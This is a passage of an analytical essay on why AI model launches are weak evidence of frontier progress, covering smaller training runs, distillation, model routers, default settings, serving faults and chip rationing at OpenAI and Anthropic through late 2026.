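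These savings don't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI attributes this mostly to a lack of time. Post-training takes many experiments, and each one is slower and more expensive on a larger model. It also takes specially prepared data, and OpenAI didn't have enough. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a "GPT-5" since late 2023. So OpenAI took a smaller model and did as much post-training on it as the schedule allowed. Its total spending on research compute probably still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

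Epoch AI mentions serving cost only in a footnote. It thinks cost was probably another reason for the smaller model, but says it is unclear how much cost mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a cheap one. The reason for the smaller model affects what the launch implies about a slowdown. In the worked example, a weak launch left the probability of a slowdown at 39% if the developer had optimized for cost and at 77% if it had released its best model. By Epoch AI's account, GPT-5 fits neither case well, because it was the best model OpenAI could finish by August, but OpenAI knew how to make its base bigger.

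Epoch AI also forecast that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training compute was growing too fast to stay a small part of the total. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, but the forecast is hard to check because the leading companies usually keep their training compute secret. OpenAI has since published a curve of its models' pre-training loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. The loss falls over time, which is consistent with larger training runs, but better data and algorithms also lower it.

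### A modest training run can produce a leading model

Anthropic broke with that secrecy in December 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. These lower-compute models include some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes post-training. So Anthropic reached the frontier in 2026 with less than a tenth of the compute that GPT-5 would have needed a year earlier under the old pattern.

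IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. It quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training runs and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms. McCandlish accepted that publishing the figure would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, which is a reason to take it seriously, though the figure also makes the company look efficient.

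"Most" allows for exceptions, which may be the strongest models. In a reply to backslashN, the LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's wording is consistent with larger runs for Fable, the closely related Mythos and probably Opus 5.5. If those runs were larger, the 10²⁶ figure applies mainly to the middle of the product range.

The size of a training run is a poor guide to the capability of the resulting model. That link had already weakened by 2025, so GPT-5's smaller training run compared with GPT-4.5's was weak evidence that progress had stalled. The weaker link also undercuts the defense that a disappointing model was merely small. If small training runs can produce leading models, a developer making fast progress should disappoint less often when it launches a model from a small run, so the model's size explains less of the disappointment.

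Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, recommends pre-training loss as a research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But this loss doesn't measure anything the model learns later from reinforcement learning. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ a great deal in what they can do for a customer. The calculations in the previous pages hold loss fixed, so they don't capture these differences either.

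### How distillation works

A developer that already has a large model (the teacher) can train a smaller one (the student) to imitate it. This is called distillation, and Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues set out the modern version in 2015.

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns to predict the token that comes next in a text, such as "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is". In distillation, a teacher model instead supplies probabilities for the next token, perhaps 80% for Canberra, 15% for Sydney and 5% for Melbourne. These probabilities, called soft targets, contain information that the single right answer lacks, such as that Sydney is the most plausible wrong answer. Hinton's group named this information "dark knowledge". It is one of several theories of why distillation works, and researchers have not agreed on one, according to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and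 colleagues, 2025).

The student's loss compares its own probabilities with the teacher's:

loss = −τ² × Σ p_teacher(a) × log p_student(a)

The sum runs over every token a that could come next. If τ = 1 and the student gives the three cities probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, its loss is 0.70. The lowest loss it can reach is 0.61, when its probabilities equal the teacher's. In ordinary training, the loss would instead be lowest if the student put 100% on Canberra.

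The temperature τ controls how much unlikely tokens count in the student's training. Setting τ = 2 flattens both models' probabilities, so the teacher's 80, 15 and 5 percent become about 59, 26 and 15 percent. The factor τ² keeps the training signal from fading as the temperature rises. A developer can also mix this loss with the ordinary training loss. Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at τ = 1 and found that the teacher-based loss alone worked about as well as the best mixture.

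Developers can also distil through text. The teacher generates answers, with or without its reasoning, and the student trains on them. Each token then carries less information, because the text shows which token the teacher chose but not the probabilities it gave the alternatives. But the method doesn't need those probabilities, so it works even through an API. That gives a developer a reason to withhold its best model from customers who might be competitors.

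Distillation through text makes compute figures harder to interpret. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include that of the larger model that wrote its data. The same question applies to Anthropic's 10²⁶ figure. Nesov guesses that Opus 4.8 may have been partly distilled from Mythos 5. If so, its own training run accounts for only part of the compute used to make it.

### When a student matches its teacher

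Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, ran the largest controlled study of distillation they knew of. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The law they fitted to the results predicts a student's loss to within about 1%. The predicted loss is the teacher's loss plus a shortfall that shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains on more tokens. A large enough student trained on enough text comes very close to its teacher, and in some runs the student did better.

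The teacher's size affected the student only through the teacher's loss. A small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly produced equally good students if their losses were equal. Better teachers produced better students up to a point, after which a stronger teacher made the student worse because its predictions were too hard for the student to imitate. Researchers call this decline the capacity gap.

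Distillation also requires compute to train the teacher. When that compute is counted, the best student always had a higher loss than a model of the same size that used the whole budget for ordinary training. Distillation does better only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and even then only up to a certain compute budget, which rises with the size of the student. A company that already runs a flagship has a teacher it can reuse for every cheaper model in the range.

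The models in these experiments were far smaller than today's flagships, and the experiments measured their loss rather than how well they did a job. Results with larger models are mixed. Busbridge and colleagues cite Google's Gemma and Gemini families, where distillation beat ordinary pre-training, and a 2024 study that found the opposite. A student model is also likely to learn best what its training text covers. If it trains mostly on its teacher's code, it could match the teacher at programming but fall well short in an obscure branch of medicine, and a programming benchmark would not reveal the difference.

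### The cheaper models of September 2026

On 22 September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other: GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, calls them more affordable versions of the two companies' frontier models, not frontier models themselves. Sol and Luna came less than three weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI soon upgraded Sol to version 6.1.

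| Cheaper model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Developer's comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | GPT-5.6 Sol, on factual accuracy | Equal at higher effort, for about a hundredth of the cost |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | Claude Fable 5, on the coding benchmark DeepSWE | 68.8% against 69.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | GPT-6 Astra ($10 / $50), on coding, computer use and professional work | "Nearly matches" |
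| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | Claude Fable 5.1 ($10 / $50), on most work | Same level |

On these figures the public loses little by using the cheaper model, but the developers chose the comparisons, and OpenAI often chose a competitor's models. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) compares Sol mainly with Claude models, so its scores don't show how far Sol was behind Astra. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs* (Franzen, 2026) reports that both models beat their GPT-5.6 predecessors on benchmarks but remained weaker than Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* claims that the upgraded version nearly matches Astra in three kinds of work, but these don't include the hard scientific and mathematical problems that Astra is meant for.

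The only independent measurement available at launch, however, showed Sol to be no more capable than its predecessor, and Luna less capable, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026). This is thin evidence, because it is a single launch-day measurement reported by a small technology blog. But if the measurement was right, someone who followed only OpenAI's cheaper models would have seen no progress between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, in the same month that OpenAI released its strongest model yet.

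Opus 5.5 would have misled the same observer in the other direction. It costs 60% less per token than Fable 5.1, yet Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that it did better on most of the published tests. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first (Digital Matters, *Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). Two months earlier, the same firm had put Opus 5 at the top of its index (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*). Anthropic's cheaper line therefore matched or passed its expensive one twice in one summer. A newer, better-trained model can easily overtake a larger one released a few weeks or months earlier, and price is then a bad guide to which is stronger.

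Digital Matters found that Opus 5.5 was 40% cheaper to run than Opus 5 at the default effort setting but more expensive at the maximum. Opus 5 tended to answer when it was unsure, and its hallucination rate, or how often it made things up, reached 50%. A customer who needed reliable answers could have found it disappointing even while it led the index.

The public evidence doesn't establish that any of these models was distilled from a flagship. OpenAI said that it trained Sol and Luna with methods similar to Astra's, which could include distillation or just mean the same recipe on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) presents the model as the first of a new family. Nesov thinks it benefited from new and more efficient pre-training, which would make it more a newer design than a copy of Fable.

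### What a student reveals about its teacher

If a developer confirms that a model is distilled, the teacher could usually solve the hard problems that the student solves. But some student models trained by Busbridge and colleagues beat their teachers, and a developer can improve a student further with reinforcement learning. Even in those cases, the developer's internal frontier is at least as capable as the student, because the developer has the student.

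We can infer much less about a teacher from its student's failures. Because of the capacity gap, a small student may do no better with a stronger teacher, or may even do worse. Luna could in principle have got worse because Astra was so strong, but this would be odd, since a competent developer can try several teachers and keep the best student. A simpler explanation is that the developer made Luna smaller to reach a price of ten cents. Either way, the smallest model in a range is close to useless for judging whether the largest has improved.

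Anthropic's Opus 4.7 shows how far a released model can fall short of its developer's best. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the company's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 landed one point above that trend, within the margin of error, according to a company statement quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*. Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful Anthropic model, was already well above the trend. Someone who saw only Opus 4.7 would have concluded that Anthropic was improving at its usual speed. Readers of the analysis wondered whether Anthropic had distilled Opus 4.7 from Mythos, in which case progress on Mythos might have kept Opus 4.7 on trend, but they had no way to find out.

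One of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a PhD student, expected companies to train a large base model, keep it to themselves and distil it "to their cheaper models that they do inference on". The cost of serving large models makes this plausible, but the student was not inside one of the companies and was describing what they might do with future models that can automate research.

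A good cheap model also doesn't prove that its developer has a better one. With enough compute, ordinary training produces a small model as good as any distilled one, so the developer could have a powerful unreleased teacher or no teacher. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer has a much stronger unreleased model. If an excellent cheap model is 60% likely when the developer has one and 50% likely when it doesn't, seeing one raises the estimate only to about 55%.

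Only the developer can provide better evidence, and it tends to do so late. The loss curve Anthropic published in December 2026 ends with three models it had never released, dated August, September and November, as 机器之心 reports. So Anthropic already had at least one unreleased model when it launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and the public learned of it ten weeks later. The chart doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 was distilled from that model.

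## Routing, default settings and what most users meet

A developer with both a large model and a small one must also decide which of them answers each question. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a router, software that sends some requests to a cheap model and others to an expensive one. GPT-5 was a family that included a fast main model, a slower reasoning model, smaller versions of both and a "pro" version. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users took it for a single model. Two people could ask GPT-5 the same question, get answers from different models, and disagree about how good it was.

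### How a router chooses

One way to save money is to try the cheap model first. In *FrugalGPT* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou arranged several models in a chain. A small scoring model rated how likely each answer was to be reliable, and the question moved on to the next model only if the score was too low. On their tests, the chain could match GPT-4 at up to 98% lower cost. But hard questions take longer, because the user waits for the cheap models to fail before the expensive one starts.

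The router in *RouteLLM* (2024), by Isaac Ong and colleagues, chooses between a strong model and a weaker, cheaper one before either has answered. They trained a classifier on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. For each new question, the classifier estimates how likely the strong model is to give the better answer, and the router sends the question to that model if the estimate is above a threshold. In some tests this cut costs by more than half without hurting quality.

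The developer sets the threshold, and we can write it as a price. Let g be the gain from using the strong model, meaning how much more likely it is than the fast one to answer correctly. Let V be what a correct answer is worth to the developer, and c the extra cost of the strong model. The strong model is worth using when

g × V > c

Suppose a correct answer is worth 5 cents and the strong model costs 1 cent more per question than the fast one. The router should then use the strong model whenever it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. If chips become scarce and the extra cost doubles, the threshold rises to 40 points. Consider a question that the strong model answers correctly 80% of the time and the fast one 50%. The router now sends it to the fast model, so the user gets worse answers even though neither model has changed.

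The routing rule depends on how much better the expensive model would do than the cheaper one, not on how hard the problem is. If neither model can solve a problem, sending it to the expensive one wastes money.

OpenAI has described its router only in outline. According to the system card quoted in Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, the router took into account the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on measured correctness, which answers users preferred, and when they switched models by hand. If users dislike waiting, their behaviour may train a router to use the slow model less often than accuracy alone would justify.

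Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing at the University of Illinois, told Goldman that getting it to work well is "very nontrivial" and compared the task to building a recommendation system like Amazon's, which takes many specialists several years.

### Four months of automatic routing

The router failed almost as soon as GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Altman said the fault made the model seem "way dumber" for part of a day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025). A broken router accounts for bad answers and has nothing to do with how fast OpenAI's research is moving, so anyone who formed an opinion during those hours should have tried the model again later.

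The fault can't explain much of the wider disappointment, though, because people were still disappointed after OpenAI fixed it. Several days later, William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Goldman that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was "not noticeably better".

OpenAI soon let users overrule the router by choosing Fast or Thinking mode instead of Auto. Altman expected most people to stay on Auto, as The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. Automatic routing brought reasoning models to more people. Shortly after the launch, Altman said that the share of free users who used one had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%.

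On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching for free and Go users. From then on they got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they picked Thinking from a menu. OpenAI said in its release note, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, that it made the change "to maximize choice".

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* relays a fuller account from WIRED. A source familiar with the decision said the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Sending them more questions was also expensive. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience.

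Cost and users' impatience probably both mattered. OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, who also have to wait for slow answers but help pay for them, which suggests that cost was a factor. But if the report about daily use is right, OpenAI would have had a reason to make the fast model the default even with plenty of chips, so the default product partly reflects how long people are willing to wait.

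### What free users get now

OpenAI has replaced the free default several times since, and each time paying customers had something stronger.

| Date | Default on a free account | Reserved for paying customers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5, with automatic routing | GPT-5 Pro |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | Automatic routing |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
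| October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
| Late November 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 |

Similar names, such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May, make the differences between models easy to miss. In July, free users could use Terra, a mid-range GPT-5.6 model, in OpenAI's work and coding tools, but their ordinary chats still ran on the older default, according to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026).

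The October change was the most confusing. Under OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), "GPT-6" meant Sol on the paid plans and Luna on Free and Go, so free users were judging GPT-6 by Luna. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 presented this as OpenAI giving its latest flagship to free users, in *一觉醒来，面向12亿用户GPT-6直接免费，OpenAI成“豆包”了* (2026), but also reported that an outside index placed GPT-6 Luna below two other small models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5.

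Even OpenAI's own documentation was inconsistent about the free default. At the end of October, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still listed GPT-5.6 Luna, three weeks after the release notes had announced its successor. The gap between plans widened again in November, when GPT-6.2 reached Plus and the more expensive plans. Free and Go users got neither the model nor a date for it, according to *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (Schock, 2026).

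The free default still improves, sometimes a lot. In OpenAI's August tests on a set of financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna than with the old default, GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with Sol (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). These are OpenAI's own tests, but they suggest that a free user could see most of that summer's progress on everyday factual questions. The default is most likely to mislead on problems that need long reasoning.

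### How much of a better model gets through

A simple formula gives the quality that users observe. If a share r of hard questions reaches the strong model, then

observed quality = r × q_strong + (1 − r) × q_fast

where q is the fraction of hard questions that each model solves. Suppose the strong model solves 80%, the fast one solves 50%, and 7% of questions reach the strong one. Users then see 0.07 × 80% + 0.93 × 50%, or about 52%. A model that solves four hard questions in five is on offer, and the product seems to solve barely half.

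The 7% comes from Altman's figure for free users, which counted people rather than questions. Someone who used a reasoning model once and the fast model twenty times would still count toward it. If the 7% sent a quarter of their questions to the reasoning model, and each asked as many questions as other users, only 1.75% of all questions would reach it. Observed quality would be 50.5%, and the other 93% of users would see 50%.

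A good router does better than this because it saves the strong model for hard questions. Suppose 20% of all questions are hard, and the router can send 7% of all questions to the strong model. If it sends only hard ones, 35% of the hard questions reach the strong model and users see 60.5%. A router that sends the same share of questions to the same model, but picks them at random, gives users 52%.

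The formula also shows that little of an improvement in the best model reaches a typical user. If the strong model improves from 80% to 90%, observed quality rises only from 52.1% to 52.8%. If the fast model also gets one point worse, observed quality falls to 51.9%, and users would report that the product had declined in the same month that its best model improved greatly.

A casual tester could not detect a rise of 0.7 points. They would need to ask each version of the product about 80,000 hard questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If they tested the strong model directly, they could detect its ten-point gain with about 200 questions per version.

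Routing can also make progress look faster than it is. If a strong model scores 80% on hard questions and a weaker one scores 50%, a developer that raises the share sent to the strong model from 1% to 30% lifts the product's average score from 50.3% to 59% without any advance in research. An impressive answer still sets a lower bound on what the developer's best model can do, since some model in the system produced it. But an improvement in the product may only mean that the developer is sending more questions to the strong model.

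### Reasoning effort

Since August 2026, OpenAI has used one model for Plus and Pro subscribers' quick answers and deeper reasoning. These subscribers now mainly choose how long the model reasons, using an effort slider, rather than which model answers. Free users have a Think button, which gives Luna more time but doesn't switch them to Sol.

Developers often run launch benchmarks at high effort, while the app starts at a lower setting. For instance, OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Luna equals GPT-5.6 Sol on factual accuracy applies to Luna at higher effort. The mixture formula also works for effort levels within one model. Suppose a model solves 50% of hard problems at Instant, 65% at Medium and 80% at Extra High, and the app starts at Instant. The launch chart would show 80%, but a customer who never changed the setting would get 50%.

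Some customers can't reproduce the chart. At the end of October, Plus subscribers could set GPT-6 Sol to Medium or High in a chat, but only Pro, Business and Enterprise customers could choose Extra High.

Anthropic had the same problem with paying users of its coding tool, Claude Code. In March 2026 it lowered the tool's default effort from high to medium because high effort sometimes kept users waiting too long. Users complained that Claude had become less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the higher setting in April. In a postmortem that month, Anthropic called the change the wrong trade-off and described other causes, including a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. Users were right that the product had got worse, but their complaints would have been misleading evidence about Anthropic's research.

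### Serving faults and substituted models

A developer can also serve the right model badly. In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem of three overlapping bugs that had degraded Claude's answers over the previous weeks. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, and about 30% of people who used Claude Code while the bug was active had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

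If the misrouted answers were, hypothetically, 20 points less accurate than usual, average accuracy in the worst hour would have fallen by only 3.2 points. Yet almost a third of Claude Code users could have had a bad answer to complain about. The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to the size of a fault. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem users were reporting. The company said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, a claim outsiders cannot easily check.

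Outsiders can check whether a service is running the open-weight model it claims to host. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin sent the same prompts to commercial services that hosted Meta's Llama models and to reference copies they ran themselves. They then tested statistically whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same model. For 11 of the 31 services, the answers differed from those of Meta's published weights.

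A company may have stored the model's parameters with less numerical precision to save memory, or changed some other setting, so a mismatch doesn't prove that it secretly swapped in a cheaper model. But a customer who judged Llama by one of those 11 services was judging something slightly different from what Meta released. The test requires a trusted copy of the model for comparison, so nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can run it in the same way on GPT-6 or Claude.

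### Whether careful reviewers are fooled

Paying users and developers can choose the strong model themselves, so a competent reviewer usually shouldn't mistake the default for the best model on sale. This limits how much of a disappointing launch routing can excuse. One reviewer, writing in the newsletter Interconnects, planned from the start to avoid the router by using GPT-5 Thinking for everything except trivial questions. The same post reported that GPT-5 had come first in every category on LMArena (the later name of Chatbot Arena) and first on Artificial Analysis's composite benchmark, results that didn't depend on what free users were getting.

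Developers have even more control, because in the API they choose the model by name and can set its reasoning effort. Some developers also complained of worse performance after the GPT-5 launch, and ChatGPT's router can't explain the complaints of any who were using the API. If independent testers are still disappointed by the strongest model on sale at its highest effort, routing and default settings aren't the cause. The model may still be small, or the company may have a better one in reserve, but those explanations need separate evidence.

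The objection is weaker when it relies on customers in general, because most people who pay for access to the strong model don't use it. A poll of paying subscribers would mainly measure their experience of the default setting. Before the router, only 7% of Plus subscribers used a reasoning model on a given day, and with the router, 76% still didn't. Users largely ignored the menu for switching models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*.

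Careful reviewers can also test the wrong model by accident. In August, OpenAI tuned a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation and made it available only in the chat part of ChatGPT, while the work and coding tools kept a different version under the same name. In October, the chat menu showed "GPT-6" without the name "Sol". Plus subscribers could use GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, but only in the work and coding tools, so a subscriber who tested "GPT-6" in an ordinary chat would have missed it despite having paid for access.

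Timing also causes trouble because first impressions form within a day or two. According to The Decoder, only Pro subscribers could pick GPT-5's Thinking and Pro versions directly the day after it came out, and OpenAI added both to the main menu a day later. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Astra went first to a limited set of organizations in the Daybreak access programme, with paying customers and API developers to follow "in the coming days". Until then, reviewers outside the programme could rely only on OpenAI's account of the model.

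## Compute rationing: how scarce chips limit what is offered

Compute rationing means dividing scarce chips among research, training and users, with limits on what each gets. The developer has to decide how many chips a product gets before a router can divide the product's computing power among users' questions.

### Where the chips go

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, only about a quarter of it ($1.8 billion) on answering users. The other $5 billion went to research and development. About $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of released models, and the rest paid for experiments, basic research and synthetic training data. So about two thirds of the total went to work that no customer used directly. The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which projected spending for the last quarter. It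 also leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

That split is now out of date. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. This implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, of which $9 billion was projected to go to research. If both figures are right, research fell from about three quarters of OpenAI's compute to just over half in one year.

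Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. It spent about $6.8 billion on compute in all of 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate relayed by the blog awesomecapital (2026). The 2026 totals don't separate research from serving users, so they don't show whether the share spent on serving is still growing.

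When a company can't rent more chips, serving a model takes chips away from other work, so the company loses the value of that work on top of paying the rent. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and an hour of experiments on it is worth $6 to the company in future products. A powerful model that earns $4 per chip-hour more than covers the rent, but each hour spent serving it leaves the company $2 worse off than running experiments would. The company will hold the model back until it can get more chips, charge more or make the model cheaper to run.

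OpenAI faced this choice in March 2025, when its new image generator went viral. Altman wrote that "our GPUs are melting" (GPUs are the chips that run most AI models) and announced a limit of three images a day for free users (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said the company had also moved "a bunch of compute from research" to keep up with demand, which meant "sacrificing the future for the present". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* treated this as something of an excuse for falling behind Google.

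Even if the chip shortage was an excuse, it was an awkward one. The earlier comparison to a sprinkler turned on by hand assumed that a shortage weakens the product without slowing research. But if the company takes chips from research to serve users, the shortage also slows progress on its internal frontier models.

### How developers ration

A few days after the GPT-5 launch, Altman published OpenAI's priorities for allocating compute, which The Stack reproduced. Paying ChatGPT users came first and were to get more total usage than before. API demand came second, up to the capacity OpenAI had already allocated, which left room for about 30% growth. Improving the free tier came third, even though Wildeford estimates in *GPT-5* that free users made up about 98% of all users. New API demand beyond the allocated capacity came last.

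Developers can also make some customers wait. In February 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was out of GPUs, so GPT-4.5 went to Pro subscribers first, and Plus subscribers had to wait for tens of thousands more chips. Developers can also cap usage, as OpenAI does when it switches ChatGPT subscribers to a mini version after they reach a message limit. Or they can charge more, as OpenAI did when it limited some "compute-intensive offerings" to Pro subscribers and charged extra fees for others (Briefly's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is testing new features*). Some rationing is unplanned. The Information reported that Claude became less reliable in early 2026 as Anthropic's servers failed to keep up with demand.

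Usage caps, high prices and delayed access don't hide much of a model's capability from a determined reviewer. A cap limits how many questions someone can ask but doesn't make the first answer worse, and a reviewer can pay the high price or wait two weeks. Rationing hides more when the developer shortens the model's thinking for everyone or doesn't sell the model at all.

### Altman's claim about better models

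Altman described the last of these situations a week after the GPT-5 launch. He told reporters over dinner that OpenAI had better models, but "we just can't offer them, because we don't have the capacity" (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

Altman had two motives for citing a chip shortage. It excused the launch, and it gave investors a reason to pay for more chips. One of the guests, writing in Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, thought the company was "clearly doing damage control", and Altman told the table to expect OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on data centres. The reporters had no way to check whether there was a shortage.

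The first half of the claim, that better models existed, is easy to believe, because a developer is often testing its next model when it launches the current one. But "better" could mean slightly better, or GPT-5 with far more time to think. Altman might well have said the same thing in any of these cases, so his statement is weak evidence of a large internal lead. Suppose an observer thought a large lead was 50% likely, and that Altman was 80% likely to make the statement if there was one and 50% likely if there wasn't. Hearing it should raise the observer's estimate to about 62%.

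The second half, about capacity, has more support. OpenAI was visibly rationing compute that week. Altman said that API traffic had doubled in 48 hours and "We're out of GPUs", according to a passage from The Verge excerpted by OODA Loop. But a shortage doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't sell a better model to a few people through its existing $200-a-month plan. If that model needed 20 times as much compute per user as GPT-5, offering it to one user in a thousand would have added only about 2% to the serving load. The shortage was a good reason not to give such a model to 700 million people, so it explains OpenAI's choice of default model much better than it explains why it released nothing better. OpenAI might have had other reasons to wait, such as unfinished safety testing, but Altman blamed capacity.

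Later releases gave the claim mixed support. Altman had expected OpenAI's computing fleet to roughly double within five months of the launch. GPT-5.1, released three months into that period, in November, was no better than GPT-5, but GPT-5.2 in December was much stronger. It scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 17.6% for GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. But four months is long enough to improve a model a lot, so GPT-5.2 may not have existed in a useful form at the time of the dinner. If a much stronger model had been finished in August and needed only chips, November would have been an obvious time to release it. OpenAI probably had better models when Altman spoke, but the releases don't show that they were much better.

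### The chip shortage of 2026

Rental prices are better evidence of a shortage than an executive's word, because customers are spending their own money. Wiblin says the cost of a given amount of compute had fallen by about 30% a year for a decade. But between December 2025 and July 2026, the price of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by 50%. On the old trend it would have fallen by almost a fifth, so customers were paying roughly 80% more than they otherwise would have. The price rose even though the world's available compute was tripling every year.

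In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which makes the competing Grok models, $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). The largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year, but Axios reported in *AI's compute wars* (2026) that even this wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. In October, Forlini (2026) wrote in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic's success depends on access to compute.

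Despite a real chip shortage, OpenAI and Anthropic sold very strong models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, at $50 per million output tokens and let the price limit demand. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026, so by then each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in more than three dollars of revenue. A developer that blames a chip shortage for not offering a flagship model therefore has to explain why it couldn't sell one at a high price.

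### What more compute did for o3

In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, test a preview of its o3 reasoning model on the first version of the benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for two levels of compute, 6 and 1,024 samples per puzzle. The table compares these results with those of two models that OpenAI later sold.

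| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Released o3, high effort | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |

The two preview results show the effect of compute most clearly because they came from the same model. Using about 172 times as much compute cut the failure rate by about half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. But that is more than seven doublings of compute, and each lowered the failure rate by only about 1.6 percentage points on average. Paying a person to solve a puzzle would have cost about $5.

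When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it scored 41% on ARC-AGI at low effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At high effort it often returned no answer, and the 60.8% score comes from a later ARC Prize test. The preview had shown what o3 could do on a budget that almost no customer would pay, and Wildeford calls the rollout slow and underwhelming compared with the "sky-high December expectations".

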